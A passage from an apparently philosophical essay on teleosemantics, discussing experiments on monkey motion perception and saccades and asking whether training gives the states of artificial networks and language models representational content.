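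Teleosemantics can answer his point about known meanings, since a mapping rule depends on past successes and nobody has to know it. Brightness is a harder problem. If the animal hunted in all sorts of light, a given firing rate in a single cell would not have corresponded to one direction across its successful hunts, so there would be no simple rule for that cell. The rule might instead hold for a population in which other cells compensate for brightness.

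*Intro to the Symposium*, by Sprevak and Fallon, introduces a journal issue on representation that contains two other criticisms. Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan think participants in the debate have wrongly assumed that single neurons encode information in their spikes and that this is fundamental to neural representation. They propose that talking of neural representation commits us to "latent structures", which govern how the whole organism responds. These structures could take many physical forms, so how an isolated neuron responds may be largely irrelevant to them.

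Suppose the rat that bites red things also presses a lever to get something red, and stops doing both when it is full. We could infer that it has some lasting structure that connects red with food, without knowing whether that structure consists of synapses or something else. This fits Cao's view that content belongs at the level of the organism. But it leaves open the earlier question of what the structure represents. Red things, food and red food would all fit the rat's behaviour so far, and we would still need to know which of them explains its success.

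In the same issue, Kevin Mitchell suggests that neuroscientists should stop trying to match spikes with represented contents and look instead for relations between an organism and its environment that are meaningful to the organism, such as being good or bad for its continued existence. In his essay for The Transmitter, *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?*, Mitchell distinguishes neural signals from representations. A stretch reflex responds to the lengthening of a muscle without making this information available to the rest of the nervous system. The visual system makes its information available, usually in patterns across populations of neurons. Mitchell claims that the circuits that interpret these patterns are causally sensitive to their meaning and not to the exact details of the firing.

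This claim can sound mysterious, since a circuit can respond only to physical activity, but an example helps. An animal learns that a tone predicts food, and later learns that the same tone predicts a shock. The tone first makes the animal approach and later makes it freeze. The activity in its ear may be the same both times, but other circuits have come to respond to that activity differently because of what followed the tone. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* contrasts work by Mitchell and Henry Potter with experiments in which researchers make rodents freeze by stimulating neurons in the amygdala. Such experiments identify neurons that can cause freezing, but they don't explain why a tone came to activate them.

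Mitchell's proposal is close to teleosemantics in relying on learning, evolution and what is good for the animal. But good and bad are too coarse to give the content of many sensory states. Prey at 20 degrees to the right is as good for a hungry animal as prey at 30 degrees, but the animal has to turn by a different amount. Mitchell's essay allows for finer contents, because it also describes the things that an animal can detect in its surroundings and cares about. He would still need something like a mapping rule to say how a particular pattern of activity stands for one of these things and not another.

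John Krakauer and William Ramsey, also in the issue, are more sceptical. They argue that neuroscientists could explain and predict just as much by calling neural states causal mediators, which carry effects from stimulus to behaviour without representing anything. In their view, evidence for a neural representation should depend partly on how higher-level computations consume the state. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends the explanatory role of content against another sceptic, Frances Egan. For a teleosemanticist, content would at least explain why the same sequence of neural events counts as a success on one occasion and a mistake on another, which a list of causes does not explain.

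### Doing without a separate consumer

Shea avoids the question of which neurons are readers by dropping the producer-consumer model for highly interconnected systems. In the visual cortex, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and many areas exchange signals with several others at once. Each area is therefore a producer for some areas and a consumer for others, often the same ones. There may be no single consumer whose successes determine the content of a given state.

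On Shea's account, the system that succeeds or fails is normally the whole organism, and an internal state gets its content from how its relation to the world helps explain the organism's success. A neuron therefore doesn't need rewards of its own. This answers Cao's competence condition, but it doesn't guarantee content for every neuron. In the example of 1,000 neurons that together control a turn, the pattern across all of them explains why the animal faces its prey, and one neuron's rate adds almost nothing. Shea could agree with Cao that the single rate has little or no content about the prey, though for a different reason.

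Without a consumer, we lose a relatively simple way to find out what a state represents, which is to ask what the consumer does in response to the state and when this has worked. In Millikan's bee example, we can see that the watching bees fly to a certain place and find nectar there without knowing how a bee's brain works. On Shea's account, we need to explain how the whole system produces its behaviour, including what its internal components are and how each affects the others. Nobody has such an explanation for most of the brain.

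It also makes the theory depend on whether the brain has suitable components. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, is sceptical of a view he attributes to Shea and calls "algorithmic homuncularism". On this view, distinct parts of the brain are vehicles for distinct contents, and the causal relations between them carry out the steps of an algorithm. Shea's toy machine fits the view because it has separate registers for position and target. If the same neurons played both roles in a real brain, in ways that changed from moment to moment, it would be hard to assign a content to any one of them. A population pattern could still be a vehicle, provided that the pattern as a whole played a stable part in the explanation. Shea can therefore drop the separate reader but must still assume that there are stable vehicles for a reader to respond to.

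## Experiments that test whether a firing rate is used

On a consumer-based theory, a firing rate that an experimenter can decode has content for the animal only if later processing depends on it in the right way. If a high rate in a certain cell means rightward motion, raising the rate artificially should make the animal act as if something were moving to the right, rather than just making it slow or clumsy. The animal must also respond this way because doing so worked in the past when things were moving to the right. A rate can keep its content after its use has stopped, for example when a drug blocks the next synapse, so present use is evidence of content but does not define it.

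*Locating representations in the brain* applies the idea of a consumer to the orientation-sensitive cells in the visual cortex of cats. According to the article, these cells represent orientation because the motor system uses their signals to adjust the cat's movements. Similarly, a person may trip on a dimly lit escalator because such a signal is wrong. This is plausible, but testing whether movement depends on these signals requires interfering with the cells.

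### Four kinds of evidence

The table lists four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, although stimulation and inactivation answer different questions.

| Evidence | Finding | Why the finding might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The rate varies with the stimulus | Later processing may ignore the rate |
| Link with choice | The rate predicts the animal's choice when the stimulus stays the same | Another area may drive both, or the choice may affect the rate |
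| Stimulation | Raising the rate shifts choices | The current may spread, or the brain may not normally use the rate for this task |
| Inactivation | Silencing the cells impairs choices | The drug may disrupt some other ability |

Pohl and colleagues describe two ways activity can correlate with both a stimulus and a behaviour without guiding the behaviour. The activity may have spilled over into an area that plays no part in the task, or the area may be monitoring what the animal does. Statistical methods can make these possibilities less likely, for example by measuring "intersection information", the information that the stimulus, the neural response and the behaviour share. But only an intervention can rule out an unrecorded common cause.

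Stimulating neurons shows which way their firing rate shifts the animal's choices, and inactivating them shows whether the animal needs that rate. If inactivation has no effect, the result is hard to interpret because other cells may have taken over.

### Motion judgements and area MT

Much of the evidence about area MT comes from one task. A monkey watches a patch of dots, some of which move together in one direction while the rest jump at random. The percentage that move together is called the coherence. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets and gets a drink for a correct answer.

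Kenneth Britten and colleagues (1992) compared how well monkeys and their own MT neurons could distinguish directions of motion. For each of more than 200 neurons, they adjusted the dots to suit the neuron, and the monkey judged whether the dots moved in the neuron's preferred direction or the opposite one. They calculated how well an observer could make the same judgement from the neuron's spike counts alone. In an invented example, a neuron averages 45 spikes for its preferred direction and 38 for the opposite one, with a standard deviation of 7 for each. An observer who compares one count from each direction, and guesses that the higher one came from the preferred direction, will be right about 76 per cent of the time. Most of the recorded neurons were about as sensitive as the monkey.

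This is puzzling, because a monkey that averaged the responses of many neurons should do much better than any one of them. Part of the explanation is that neighbouring neurons tend to share noise. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome reported in 1994 that the spike counts of pairs of MT neurons had an average correlation of about 0.12. Averaging 100 independent neurons would reduce the noise by a factor of 10, but with this correlation the factor is only about 2.8, and adding more neurons hardly helps.

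The comparison shows that MT carries enough information for the task, but so must the earlier visual areas that supply it. A closer link to behaviour comes from trials in which the dots are equally ambiguous but the monkey's choices differ. Choice probability is the chance that a neuron fires more on a randomly selected trial in which the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on one in which the monkey chose the opposite direction. A value of 0.5 means there is no link between firing and choice. Britten and colleagues reported in 1996 that the average for MT neurons was about 0.55.

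Pohl and colleagues cite a similar result from Bradley and colleagues, who showed monkeys an ambiguous picture of a transparent cylinder that seems to rotate first one way and then the other. MT activity predicted which direction the monkey reported, although the picture stayed the same.

A choice probability of 0.55 is weak evidence that a neuron influences the choice. A neuron with no influence could still have a choice probability above 0.5 if its spike counts vary together with those of neurons that do influence the choice. The choice could also influence the neuron. In a perceptual task that Pohl and colleagues describe, motor activity that reflected the choice fed back into early visual areas.

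Daniel Salzman, Britten and William Newsome (1990) therefore changed the activity directly. They placed an electrode among MT neurons with similar preferred directions, showed the dots in the part of the view to which these neurons respond, and passed a weak current through the electrode on half the trials. The monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction more often on the trials with current. In a larger study in 1992, the group found significant effects in 89 of 139 experiments, and in 86 of those 89 the monkeys' choices shifted towards the preferred direction.

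Researchers can express the size of such a shift as an equivalent change in the coherence of the dots. Suppose a monkey chooses right on 50 per cent of trials at 0 per cent coherence, and on 70 per cent of trials when 10 per cent of the dots move right. If stimulation at 0 per cent coherence also raises rightward choices to 70 per cent, it has the same effect on the monkey's choices as making 10 per cent of the dots move right. The theory predicts this kind of dependence. A current that merely disturbed the monkey would make its choices less accurate, but would not shift them towards the direction that the stimulated cells prefer.

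### Information that the monkey does not use

Many MT neurons also respond to binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' views that helps an animal judge depth. Gregory DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) stimulated MT sites that were selective for disparity and sites that were not, while monkeys judged direction. In two of three monkeys, stimulation strongly affected their judgments at sites that were not selective for disparity, but had little or no effect at sites that were. Differences in how well the neurons distinguished directions did not explain this result.

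These two monkeys seem to have relied mainly on one kind of site, although an experimenter could decode direction from either kind. On a consumer-based theory, the firing at the other sites had little or no content about direction for this task. It might still have that content for another consumer, such as a system that judges how objects move in depth.

Two consumers can also respond differently to the same activity. Salzman and Newsome (1994) had monkeys choose among eight directions while the dots moved in one direction and the stimulated neurons preferred another. The monkeys tended to choose one of those two directions rather than one in between. Jennifer Groh, Richard Born and Newsome (1997) stimulated MT while monkeys followed a moving target with their eyes. Their eye movements mostly reflected an average of the target's motion and the motion the stimulated neurons preferred.

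If the visible motion is upward and the stimulated neurons prefer rightward motion, MT has two peaks of activity. For the system that makes the choice, this pattern means "up" or "right", depending on which peak is stronger, while for the system that moves the eyes it means something closer to "up and to the right". If each system has succeeded in the past by combining the rates in its own way, the same pattern of activity can have two contents.

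### Silencing MT and LIP

According to Pohl and colleagues, chemical lesions of MT in monkeys and magnetic suppression of the corresponding area in humans both impair motion perception specifically. This specificity suggests that the impairment isn't due to generally poor vision or lack of effort, either of which would also cause more mistakes about moving dots.

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) seemed to contribute later to the same decisions. Many LIP neurons fire before the eyes move to a particular place. When one of the two targets is at that place, their rates typically climb while the monkey watches the dots, and climb faster when the coherence is higher. One would expect this if the neurons added up evidence for the choice until there was enough to act on.

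Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) recorded from MT and LIP and then inactivated each with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. LIP activity was much more strongly linked to the monkeys' choices than MT activity was. But inactivating MT severely impaired their motion judgements, while inactivating LIP had no measurable effect on them. The drug had clearly affected LIP, because it changed the monkeys' behaviour when they were free to look at either of two targets. The lack of effect on motion judgements also held across sessions and different arrangements of the display.

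Ranking the two areas by how well their activity predicted choices would have put them in the wrong order of importance for this task. The LIP activity may have resulted from the decision, or it may have helped the monkey direct its attention or prepare an eye movement.

Timothy Hanks, Jochen Ditterich and Michael Shadlen (2006) found that stimulating LIP sped up monkeys' choices of the target that the stimulated neurons responded to more strongly and slowed choices of the other target. The stimulation also slightly changed which target the monkeys chose. This shows that LIP activity can influence the decision, but not that monkeys normally need it to decide.

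Yang Zhou and David Freedman (2019) pointed out that Katz and colleagues had tested how LIP contributes to deciding where to look, but not how it contributes to evaluating the stimulus. In their own experiments, inactivating LIP impaired decisions, and more so when the moving stimulus was in the affected part of the visual field than when the targets were. To determine what LIP activity represents, neuroscientists may therefore need to distinguish signals about the stimulus from signals about where to look.

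Danique Jeurissen and colleagues (2022) inactivated LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. This biased the monkeys' decisions at first, but the bias faded within a session and weakened over several sessions, even though the neurons were still silent. This suggests that other areas compensated, which may explain why laboratories obtained different results.

Because the brain can compensate, a negative result also cannot show that LIP activity has no function. A person who loses a kidney can stay healthy because the other kidney does more work, but the lost kidney's function was still to filter blood. Similarly, LIP activity could have the function of guiding motion decisions even if the monkey can decide without it. Katz and colleagues undermined the inference from a strong correlation with choice to a function of this kind.

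### How the brain reads a map of eye movements

Inactivating neurons can also show how later processing combines their firing rates. The superior colliculus, which corresponds to the frog's optic tectum, helps control saccades, the rapid eye movements from one point to another. Each neuron in its deeper layers fires most before saccades of a particular direction and size. It also fires before a broad range of similar saccades, so many neurons fire before any one saccade.

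Choongkil Lee, William Rohrer and David Sparks (1988) asked how the rest of the brain gets one precise movement from all this activity. It might add up the movements that the neurons prefer, weighted by their rates, or it might take a weighted average:

size of saccade = sum of (rate × preferred size) ÷ sum of rates

It might also follow only the most active neurons. All three methods can produce accurate saccades when the whole population is intact, but they give different results when some of the neurons are silent.

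In an invented example, all the saccades are in the same direction, and the neurons' preferred saccade sizes are 2 degrees apart. Before a saccade of 10 degrees, the neurons that prefer 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 degrees fire at 20, 60, 100, 60 and 20 spikes per second. For saccades of other sizes, the same pattern is centered on that size. An experimenter then uses a drug to silence the neuron that prefers 10 degrees. In the table, the summing method uses a fixed scale that gave accurate saccades before the drug.

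| Target | Weighted average | Sum on a fixed scale | Most active neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | 7.4° | 5.7° | 8° |
| 10° | 10° | 6.2° | 8° or 12° |
| 12° | 12.6° | 9.7° | 12° |

Lee and colleagues silenced a small part of the colliculus with a local anaesthetic. When the target required the movement that the silenced neurons preferred, the saccade was slower than usual but still accurate. Saccades to neighbouring targets missed, erring away from the movement that the silenced neurons preferred. This is the pattern in the "weighted average" column.

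The most surprising prediction is that the saccade to 10 degrees is accurate even though the neuron normally most active for it is silent, because the neurons on either side balance each other. An experimenter who tested only this target might wrongly conclude that the silent neuron is not normally used. Compensation by other brain areas could lead to the same mistake.

Jeroen Goossens and John van Opstal have since proposed a different mechanism, in which each spike adds a tiny movement and the saccade stops after a fixed number of spikes. If fewer neurons are active, the saccade lasts longer. This is a kind of summing, but because the number of spikes is fixed, the saccade ends in much the same place as it would with averaging. The errors therefore narrow the possible mapping rules but don't identify the mechanism that carries them out.

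They also help to locate the mistake. For the target at 12 degrees, the remaining activity specifies a saccade of 12.6 degrees if the rule is a weighted average. The eyes carry out this instruction correctly, but it is 0.6 degrees too large for the target. If the rule followed the most active neuron instead, the same activity would specify 12 degrees, and the eyes would have failed to carry out that instruction. The rule can give this pattern a content even if the pattern has never occurred before, just as a bee dance at a new angle can have a content.

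### Evidence about history

Like Swampman, an accidental duplicate of a trained monkey would behave like the original in all of these experiments, even though it would have no history of success. The experiments therefore support the historical part of teleosemantics only when combined with evidence about how the animal came to respond as it does.

Researchers have some of this evidence for the dot task because they trained the monkeys themselves, giving them a drink when their choices matched the motion of the dots. If learning can create functions, that match helps explain why the monkeys' brains kept responding to MT activity in this way. When a current then makes a monkey choose rightward while the dots are moving left, the MT activity misrepresents the dots by the standard set in training.

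Liu Liu and Christopher Pack (2017) found that the effect of inactivating MT can depend on training. In monkeys that had learned to judge the motion of striped patterns, inactivating MT had little effect on their judgements. After the monkeys had trained with moving dots, inactivating it severely impaired their judgements. Liu and Pack's analysis suggests that training changed whether the monkeys relied on MT or on earlier visual areas. MT could thus carry information about a movement before the animal used it for a particular judgement.

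How the brain uses MT activity can also change within an hour. Christopher Fetsch and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small groups of MT neurons with similar preferred directions. This biased the monkeys' choices at first, but the effect weakened over tens of minutes, perhaps because later stages of processing adjusted how they responded to MT. The earlier example of an animal learning to compensate for a prism is similar. If learning can change a mapping rule, an experimenter who keeps interfering with a signal may gradually change the content the experiment was meant to measure.

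However, training does not settle every question about content. In the dot task, the monkey has to keep its eyes still, so motion on the screen always comes with motion across the retina. The rewards are therefore consistent with both "the dots are moving right" and a description of the image on the retina. To separate these two possibilities, researchers would have to reward judgements of the dots' motion while the eyes moved, or study what MT did earlier in the animal's life. The evolutionary history of MT is even harder to test because researchers cannot record from the monkey's ancestors.

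### What should count as evidence of representation?

*Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that scientists try to establish when they claim that a response represents a feature: that the response is sensitive to the feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that the brain uses the response. A response is invariant if other features make no difference to it once the feature of interest is fixed. Suppose that a cell fires at either 40 or 60 spikes per second for rightward motion. Its invariance to brightness is 0 on the paper's scale if the brightness of the dots entirely determines which rate occurs, and 1 if brightness makes no difference.

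The 2026 version of the paper calls these four features "dimensions" and does not claim that a higher score is always stronger evidence. For example, a response that changes with the task may score poorly on invariance. But the brain might represent something only when it needs to, so the change could be a sign that the brain uses the response.

MT activity does well on these four conditions, but none of them sets a standard of success. The visual states of someone wearing prism glasses could meet all four even while the wearer reaches to the wrong side. Brooke-Wilson (2019) argues in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation* that correlation and an effect on behaviour are not sufficient for representation, even together.

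Sprevak and Fallon report that Krakauer and Ramsey also direct their claim about causal mediators at Pohl and colleagues, among others. For MT, an explanation in terms of causal mediators would be that rightward motion makes certain cells fire, that their firing makes the monkey look at the right-hand target, and that a current can make the cells fire in place of the motion. This explanation predicts the results of stimulation without mentioning content.

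Krakauer and Ramsey seem to be right when the aim is to predict the monkey's next choice. Content becomes more useful for explaining why the monkey's brain is organised so that this firing leads to that choice. The organisation persisted because the choice earned a drink when the dots were moving right. A defender of causal mediators could also cite this history, but a teleosemanticist uses the same facts to say what the firing represents. Their remaining disagreement would partly be about whether to call such a relation representation. Krakauer and Ramsey themselves suggest that evidence should depend on how higher-level computations consume a state, which brings them closer to Millikan than their scepticism might make them seem.

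In *Evidence for Representation*, Aizawa argues that scientists can also infer unobserved representations from behaviour by abduction, which is inferring a hypothesis because it explains some evidence. He distinguishes this from inference to the best explanation, which also requires a theory of how to choose between rival explanations. To explain how rats found their way through mazes, Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that they have cognitive maps. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky did not report the cells now called place cells until 1971.

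Aizawa's account fits how this research developed, and he compares it to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's Nobel Prize-winning work. But abduction in his sense does not help decide between a representation and a causal mediator when both would explain the data. He also says that philosophers have yet to explain how scientists coordinate behavioural evidence with recordings from single cells. The motion experiments suggest one answer. Behavioural evidence shows that the monkey can judge direction, recordings identify cells that could supply the information, and interventions test whether they do.

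Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argue that neuroscientists have observed and manipulated neural representations, so their existence should no longer be in dispute. Drayson (2025) disagrees in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*. An electrode manipulates something real, but whether that is a representation depends on what makes a state a representation.

Richmond, in *What is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks philosophers can explain the success of this research without answering that question. On his view, talk of representation helps scientists use the structure of the environment as a model of the brain. Someone who found a computer on a beach might think of its electrical states as 1s and 0s and use arithmetic to work out how its parts affect one another. Similarly, a neuroscientist who describes hippocampal cells as representing places can use facts about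 routes and distances to model how activity changes as a mouse finds its way home.

Richmond considers this a realist view. The cells and their effects are real, and a model of them can be true or false. He denies only that we need to define representation to understand why the models work. Similarly, an ecologist can explain how trees affect fish without defining "tree" or "fish". Errors occur when the brain departs from the structure that the model takes from the environment. Scientists can ignore or study these errors, depending on what they want to explain.

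This is a good account of much of what neuroscientists do, but it makes error depend partly on their interests. When a current makes a monkey choose the wrong target, the monkey misses its drink whatever the researchers are trying to model. A teleosemanticist can use the monkey's training to explain why this is an error for the monkey. Richmond would reply that evolution and design are neither necessary nor sufficient for representational explanations to succeed. He may be right even if content depends on history, because a model can be useful without including what makes a state true or false. But then the success of such explanations in neuroscience is not, by itself, evidence for a historical theory of content.

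## Whether training gives an artificial network's states functions

The monkeys in the motion experiments got a drink when they chose correctly, and this training set a standard by which their brain activity could be wrong. Engineers also train artificial networks by correcting their errors. They can record every change the training makes to a network, which nobody can do for a monkey's brain. If content depends on history, the content of a network's states should therefore be easier to determine than that of an animal's, provided that training is the right kind of history.

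### One step of training

An artificial network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers, its weights, and uses the total to compute its own output, its activation. The weights are random at first, so the network's answers are useless. For each weight, a computer then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's error would change if the weight increased slightly. It moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

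new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Suppose a weight is 0.5, its gradient is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1. The new weight is 0.5 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.48. A gradient of 0.2 means the error changes by about 0.2 times any small change in the weight, so lowering the weight by 0.02 should reduce the error by about 0.004. In gradient descent, the computer adjusts all the weights this way at once and repeats the procedure with new examples, often many thousands of times.

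An artificial network's weights last from one input to the next, as synapses do, while its activations are like firing rates in that they occur only in response to a particular input. Training changes the weights that produce an activation together with those that determine how later units respond to it. In Millikan's terms, training adapts a producer and a consumer to each other.

### Does gradient descent select anything?

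Natural selection acted on competing variants, such as well-timed and badly timed glands, but gradient descent does not select among competing versions of a network. When a weight changes from 0.5 to 0.48, the computer calculates the new value from the gradient instead of testing both values and keeping the better one. The weight therefore takes the new value before that value has helped the network do anything. Garson and Papineau relied on competition to explain why synapses have functions and rocks on a beach do not, so a critic could argue that weights, like rocks, have no functions.

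The selected-effects theory requires only that a thing's past effects explain why it is there, and after many updates this is true of many weights. Some training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step. At 1 per cent per step, a weight that does not affect the error falls to 37 per cent of its original size after 100 steps. A useful weight keeps its size because shrinking it would raise the error, so gradient updates counteract the shrinkage. This is close to what Garson and Papineau mean by differential persistence.

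Without the shrinking, a weight might stay at 0.3 because any change would raise the error, or because it has no effect on the error. Its effect explains its value only in the first case, so training gives it a function only then. The leaking hose still has no function under this condition, even though the gas stops anyone from repairing it, because no process adjusts hoses according to what they emit. Gradient descent, however, would have given the weight a different value if its effects had been different.

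Shea's theory avoids the dispute about rivals because he counts learning from feedback as a source of functions without requiring competition. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend his approach for artificial systems. They point out that a theory based solely on evolutionary history would be hard to apply to language models, which did not evolve.

Someone who insists on competition could still appeal to derived functions. Engineers designed gradient descent to produce networks with low error, so each weight might have the derived function of helping to do this, as a chameleon's skin has the function of matching a new background. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* extends the chain back to evolution: gradient descent optimised the model, a person optimised the algorithm, and evolution optimised the person. The post adds that the theory need not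 include this chain. The chain is unnecessary if gradient descent can create functions directly, as I think the case of the useful weight suggests.

### What the error measures

A large language model is a network that receives text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text to reduce its prediction error, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next.

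Developers usually train the model further after this "pre-training". In preference tuning, people compare pairs of responses, and training makes the preferred responses more probable. In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model receives a numerical reward for a result, such as a program that passes a set of tests. Each kind of training sets a different standard of success, and the developers' intentions might set another. The table applies these standards to a hypothetical state that makes a model more likely to name Canberra as Australia's capital.

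| Source of the function | What counts as success | Possible content of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | Matching the text | "Canberra" tends to come next in texts like this |
| Preference tuning | A response that people prefer | Canberra is the capital, or people will accept "Canberra" |
| Reinforcement learning on a task | For example, booking a flight to the capital | Canberra is the capital, or the checking program will accept "Canberra" |
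| Designers' intentions | Whatever the designers wanted | Canberra is the capital, if they wanted true answers |

Whether a state is about text or about Australia matters when people write something false. Suppose that 60 per cent of the texts that name Australia's capital say Sydney and 40 per cent say Canberra, and that nothing else in the texts distinguishes them. A model predicts best by giving Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.4, with an average error of about 0.97 bits. Giving Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.1 would be right about Australia but would raise the average error to about 2.05 bits. A state that makes "Sydney" more probable is therefore doing what pre-training adjusted it to do, and it is accurate if it is about text but false if it is about Australia.

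The designers may have wanted true answers, but an account of content that relied on their intentions would be circular. Designers also choose the training procedure but not what each activation does, so it is unclear how a general wish for true answers would give a particular activation its content.

### Content without sensors or a body

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything apart from what people take them to mean. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one string of characters and find another, but can't learn what any of them refer to. Language models seem to be in the same position. In 2020 Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and begins to answer in their place. When it mentions coconuts, its messages seem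 to be about coconuts only because the castaways interpret them that way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models have states that are about the world, regardless of how anyone interprets them. The published version (2026) takes two conditions for this from teleosemantic theories. A state must stand in a suitable causal or informational relation to what it is about, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying this information. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with such states understands language or has a mind.

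Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models meet the first condition through people. What people write depends on what they see and do, so text carries information about the world. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but their thoughts can still be about it because they learned about it from others. A language model depends entirely on people's reports, but Coelho Mollo and Millière see no reason why this should deprive its states of content.

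For the second condition, they distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so, such as describing something accurately. Their main argument concerns preference tuning in which judges compare pairs of responses and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then favours internal states that help produce true answers, and favours them because they carry information about how things are. The states can have this function even if the model makes many mistakes.

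Grindrod (2024) objects that it would be odd if preference tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", made the difference between having content and lacking it, when pre-training accounts for most of what a model can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content despite their limited abilities. The reply is fair but does not settle how many of a model's states preference tuning affects. If a state arose in pre-training, and preference tuning would have left it unchanged whatever it corresponded to, then preference tuning does not explain why the model has it.

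Coelho Mollo and Millière's second argument is more tentative and applies to pre-training alone. If people can express each of 1,000 facts in 500 ways, a model could memorise 500,000 sentences, or it could store the facts and some general ways of expressing them. The second method needs much less capacity and also works for new sentences, so training to predict text may favour states that track the facts. They cite Othello-GPT, which learned to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found states in it that correspond to the position on the board, and changing these states changed the moves it predicted. Coelho Mollo and Millière think pre-training probably produces such states only in limited domains.

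If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, sensors and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for content. CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, receives pictures of the world, but its training rewards only the matching. In the robot system SayCan, a language model divides an instruction into steps for a robot to carry out, but the robot's failures never change the model's weights. The body therefore adds nothing to what the model's states represent. In newer systems, developers instead train a single network on images, instructions and movements. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that some states in these networks persist because they help the system choose actions that have the right result.

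### Text or world?

Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a consumer-based theory to a simpler kind of system and concludes that its states are about text. According to Umeå University's announcement of a talk with the same title, Mallory begins with Word2Vec, an algorithm that Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013. Word2Vec gives each word an "embedding", a list of numbers that training adjusts to help predict which words occur near one another. Mallory argues that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. The embedding of "coconut" would then describe how people use the word, not coconuts themselves. Mallory also argues that changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they represent, much as a change in the angle of a bee's dance corresponds to a change in the direction of the nectar.

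The same reading fits larger models trained only to predict text. With the toad, there was good reason to look past the nearest cause, the light from the worm, because light cannot feed a toad. But a prediction only needs to match the text. If Australia moved its capital to Perth and the training text stayed the same, every prediction would be as successful as before. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that facts about Australia explain why people wrote what they did, and so help explain why the predictions succeed. But the political decision that made Canberra the capital also helps explain this, so they would need to explain why the state represents the present capital and not that decision.

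Othello-GPT doesn't settle the matter either. The position on the board follows from the list of moves, even if nobody played the game on a real board, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a fact about the list.

Preference tuning makes the text reading harder to defend, because people can reject a response that matches plenty of existing text. The nearest condition for success is then their approval, which is not the same as truth. Suppose the people who rate a model's answers judge 90 per cent of the answers correctly. If their mistakes are random and can't be predicted from the text, a state that tracks the truth leads to approval 90 per cent of the time, and no other state could do better. If all their mistakes are popular misconceptions, a state that tracks popular opinion could lead to approval every time, so training would favour that state.

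Millikan relied on a similar point in her reply about infected flies, that a visual system cannot have the function of tracking something it receives no information about. On this reasoning, the same training procedure could give a model states about the world in one subject area and states about people's opinions in another, depending on which mistakes the raters make.

A critic could object that a language model's history of selection is connected to the world only through human raters. Human control of the rewards doesn't distinguish the model from the monkeys, whose drinks came from experimenters. But the experimenters knew which way the dots were moving because they had chosen the direction, while a rater may not know the capital of Australia. The objection is therefore strongest where raters reward whatever sounds right, and weaker where they check the answers.

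Automatic rewards do not remove the problem, because a computer program can pass a set of tests without doing what the tests were meant to check. A robot is closer to the toad. If its training rewards lifting a cup, and only a lifted cup can trigger the reward sensors, the gripper succeeds only when it closes on an actual cup, not when there is just text about cups or an image of one. Even if a body isn't necessary for content, this kind of training gives a better reason to say that a state is about things rather than some nearer sign of them.

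In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider whether a model's states might have contents that match no human concept. A state that helps the model predict both the truthful and the mistaken texts about Australia might track something like "what careless writers say about capitals". People have no single word for this, but it might be exactly what the model needs to track to predict well.

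### Is "representation" a different concept in AI?

According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept of representation in AI differs fundamentally from the concepts in cognitive science and scientific modelling. The concepts differ over what content a representation has, whether it can misrepresent, and how it is used.

The loose use of "representation" common in machine learning helps explain the doubt. Researchers might say that one way of encoding photographs is better than another because it lets a classifier sort them more accurately, without having to specify what either encoding represents about a photograph or what would make it false.

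Landau and Keren think this usage is fine for engineering but not for larger claims about reality. Their example is the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that different models become more alike as they grow and suggested that they are approaching the structure of one reality. Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each model treats as similar. Two models might both treat dogs as more like wolves than like cars, but this does not show whether their states are about animals, pictures of animals or words. In 2026 Gröger and colleagues reported that larger models are also more likely to look alike by chance, and that many of the similarities disappeared after correcting for this.

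Poth and Schuster may therefore be right about what AI researchers usually mean, but a network's states could still have content in the stricter sense. If training creates functions, a state can fail to correspond to what it is supposed to correspond to, and the way later units respond to it counts as its use. Whether a particular state meets this standard depends on that state and its history. Engineers' calling it a representation is not evidence either way.

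### Does teleosemantics assume what it should explain?

Wu (*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, 2026) asks how a physical system that represents nothing first comes to represent something. Wu is interested in states that stand for a feature of the world or of the system itself, that the system uses in a way that depends on what they are about, and that can be wrong by a standard within the system's own organisation. Wu contrasts these states with "statistical encodings", which capture regularities in data. Everyone agrees that networks have these encodings, and the question is whether training can also produce the states Wu is interested in.

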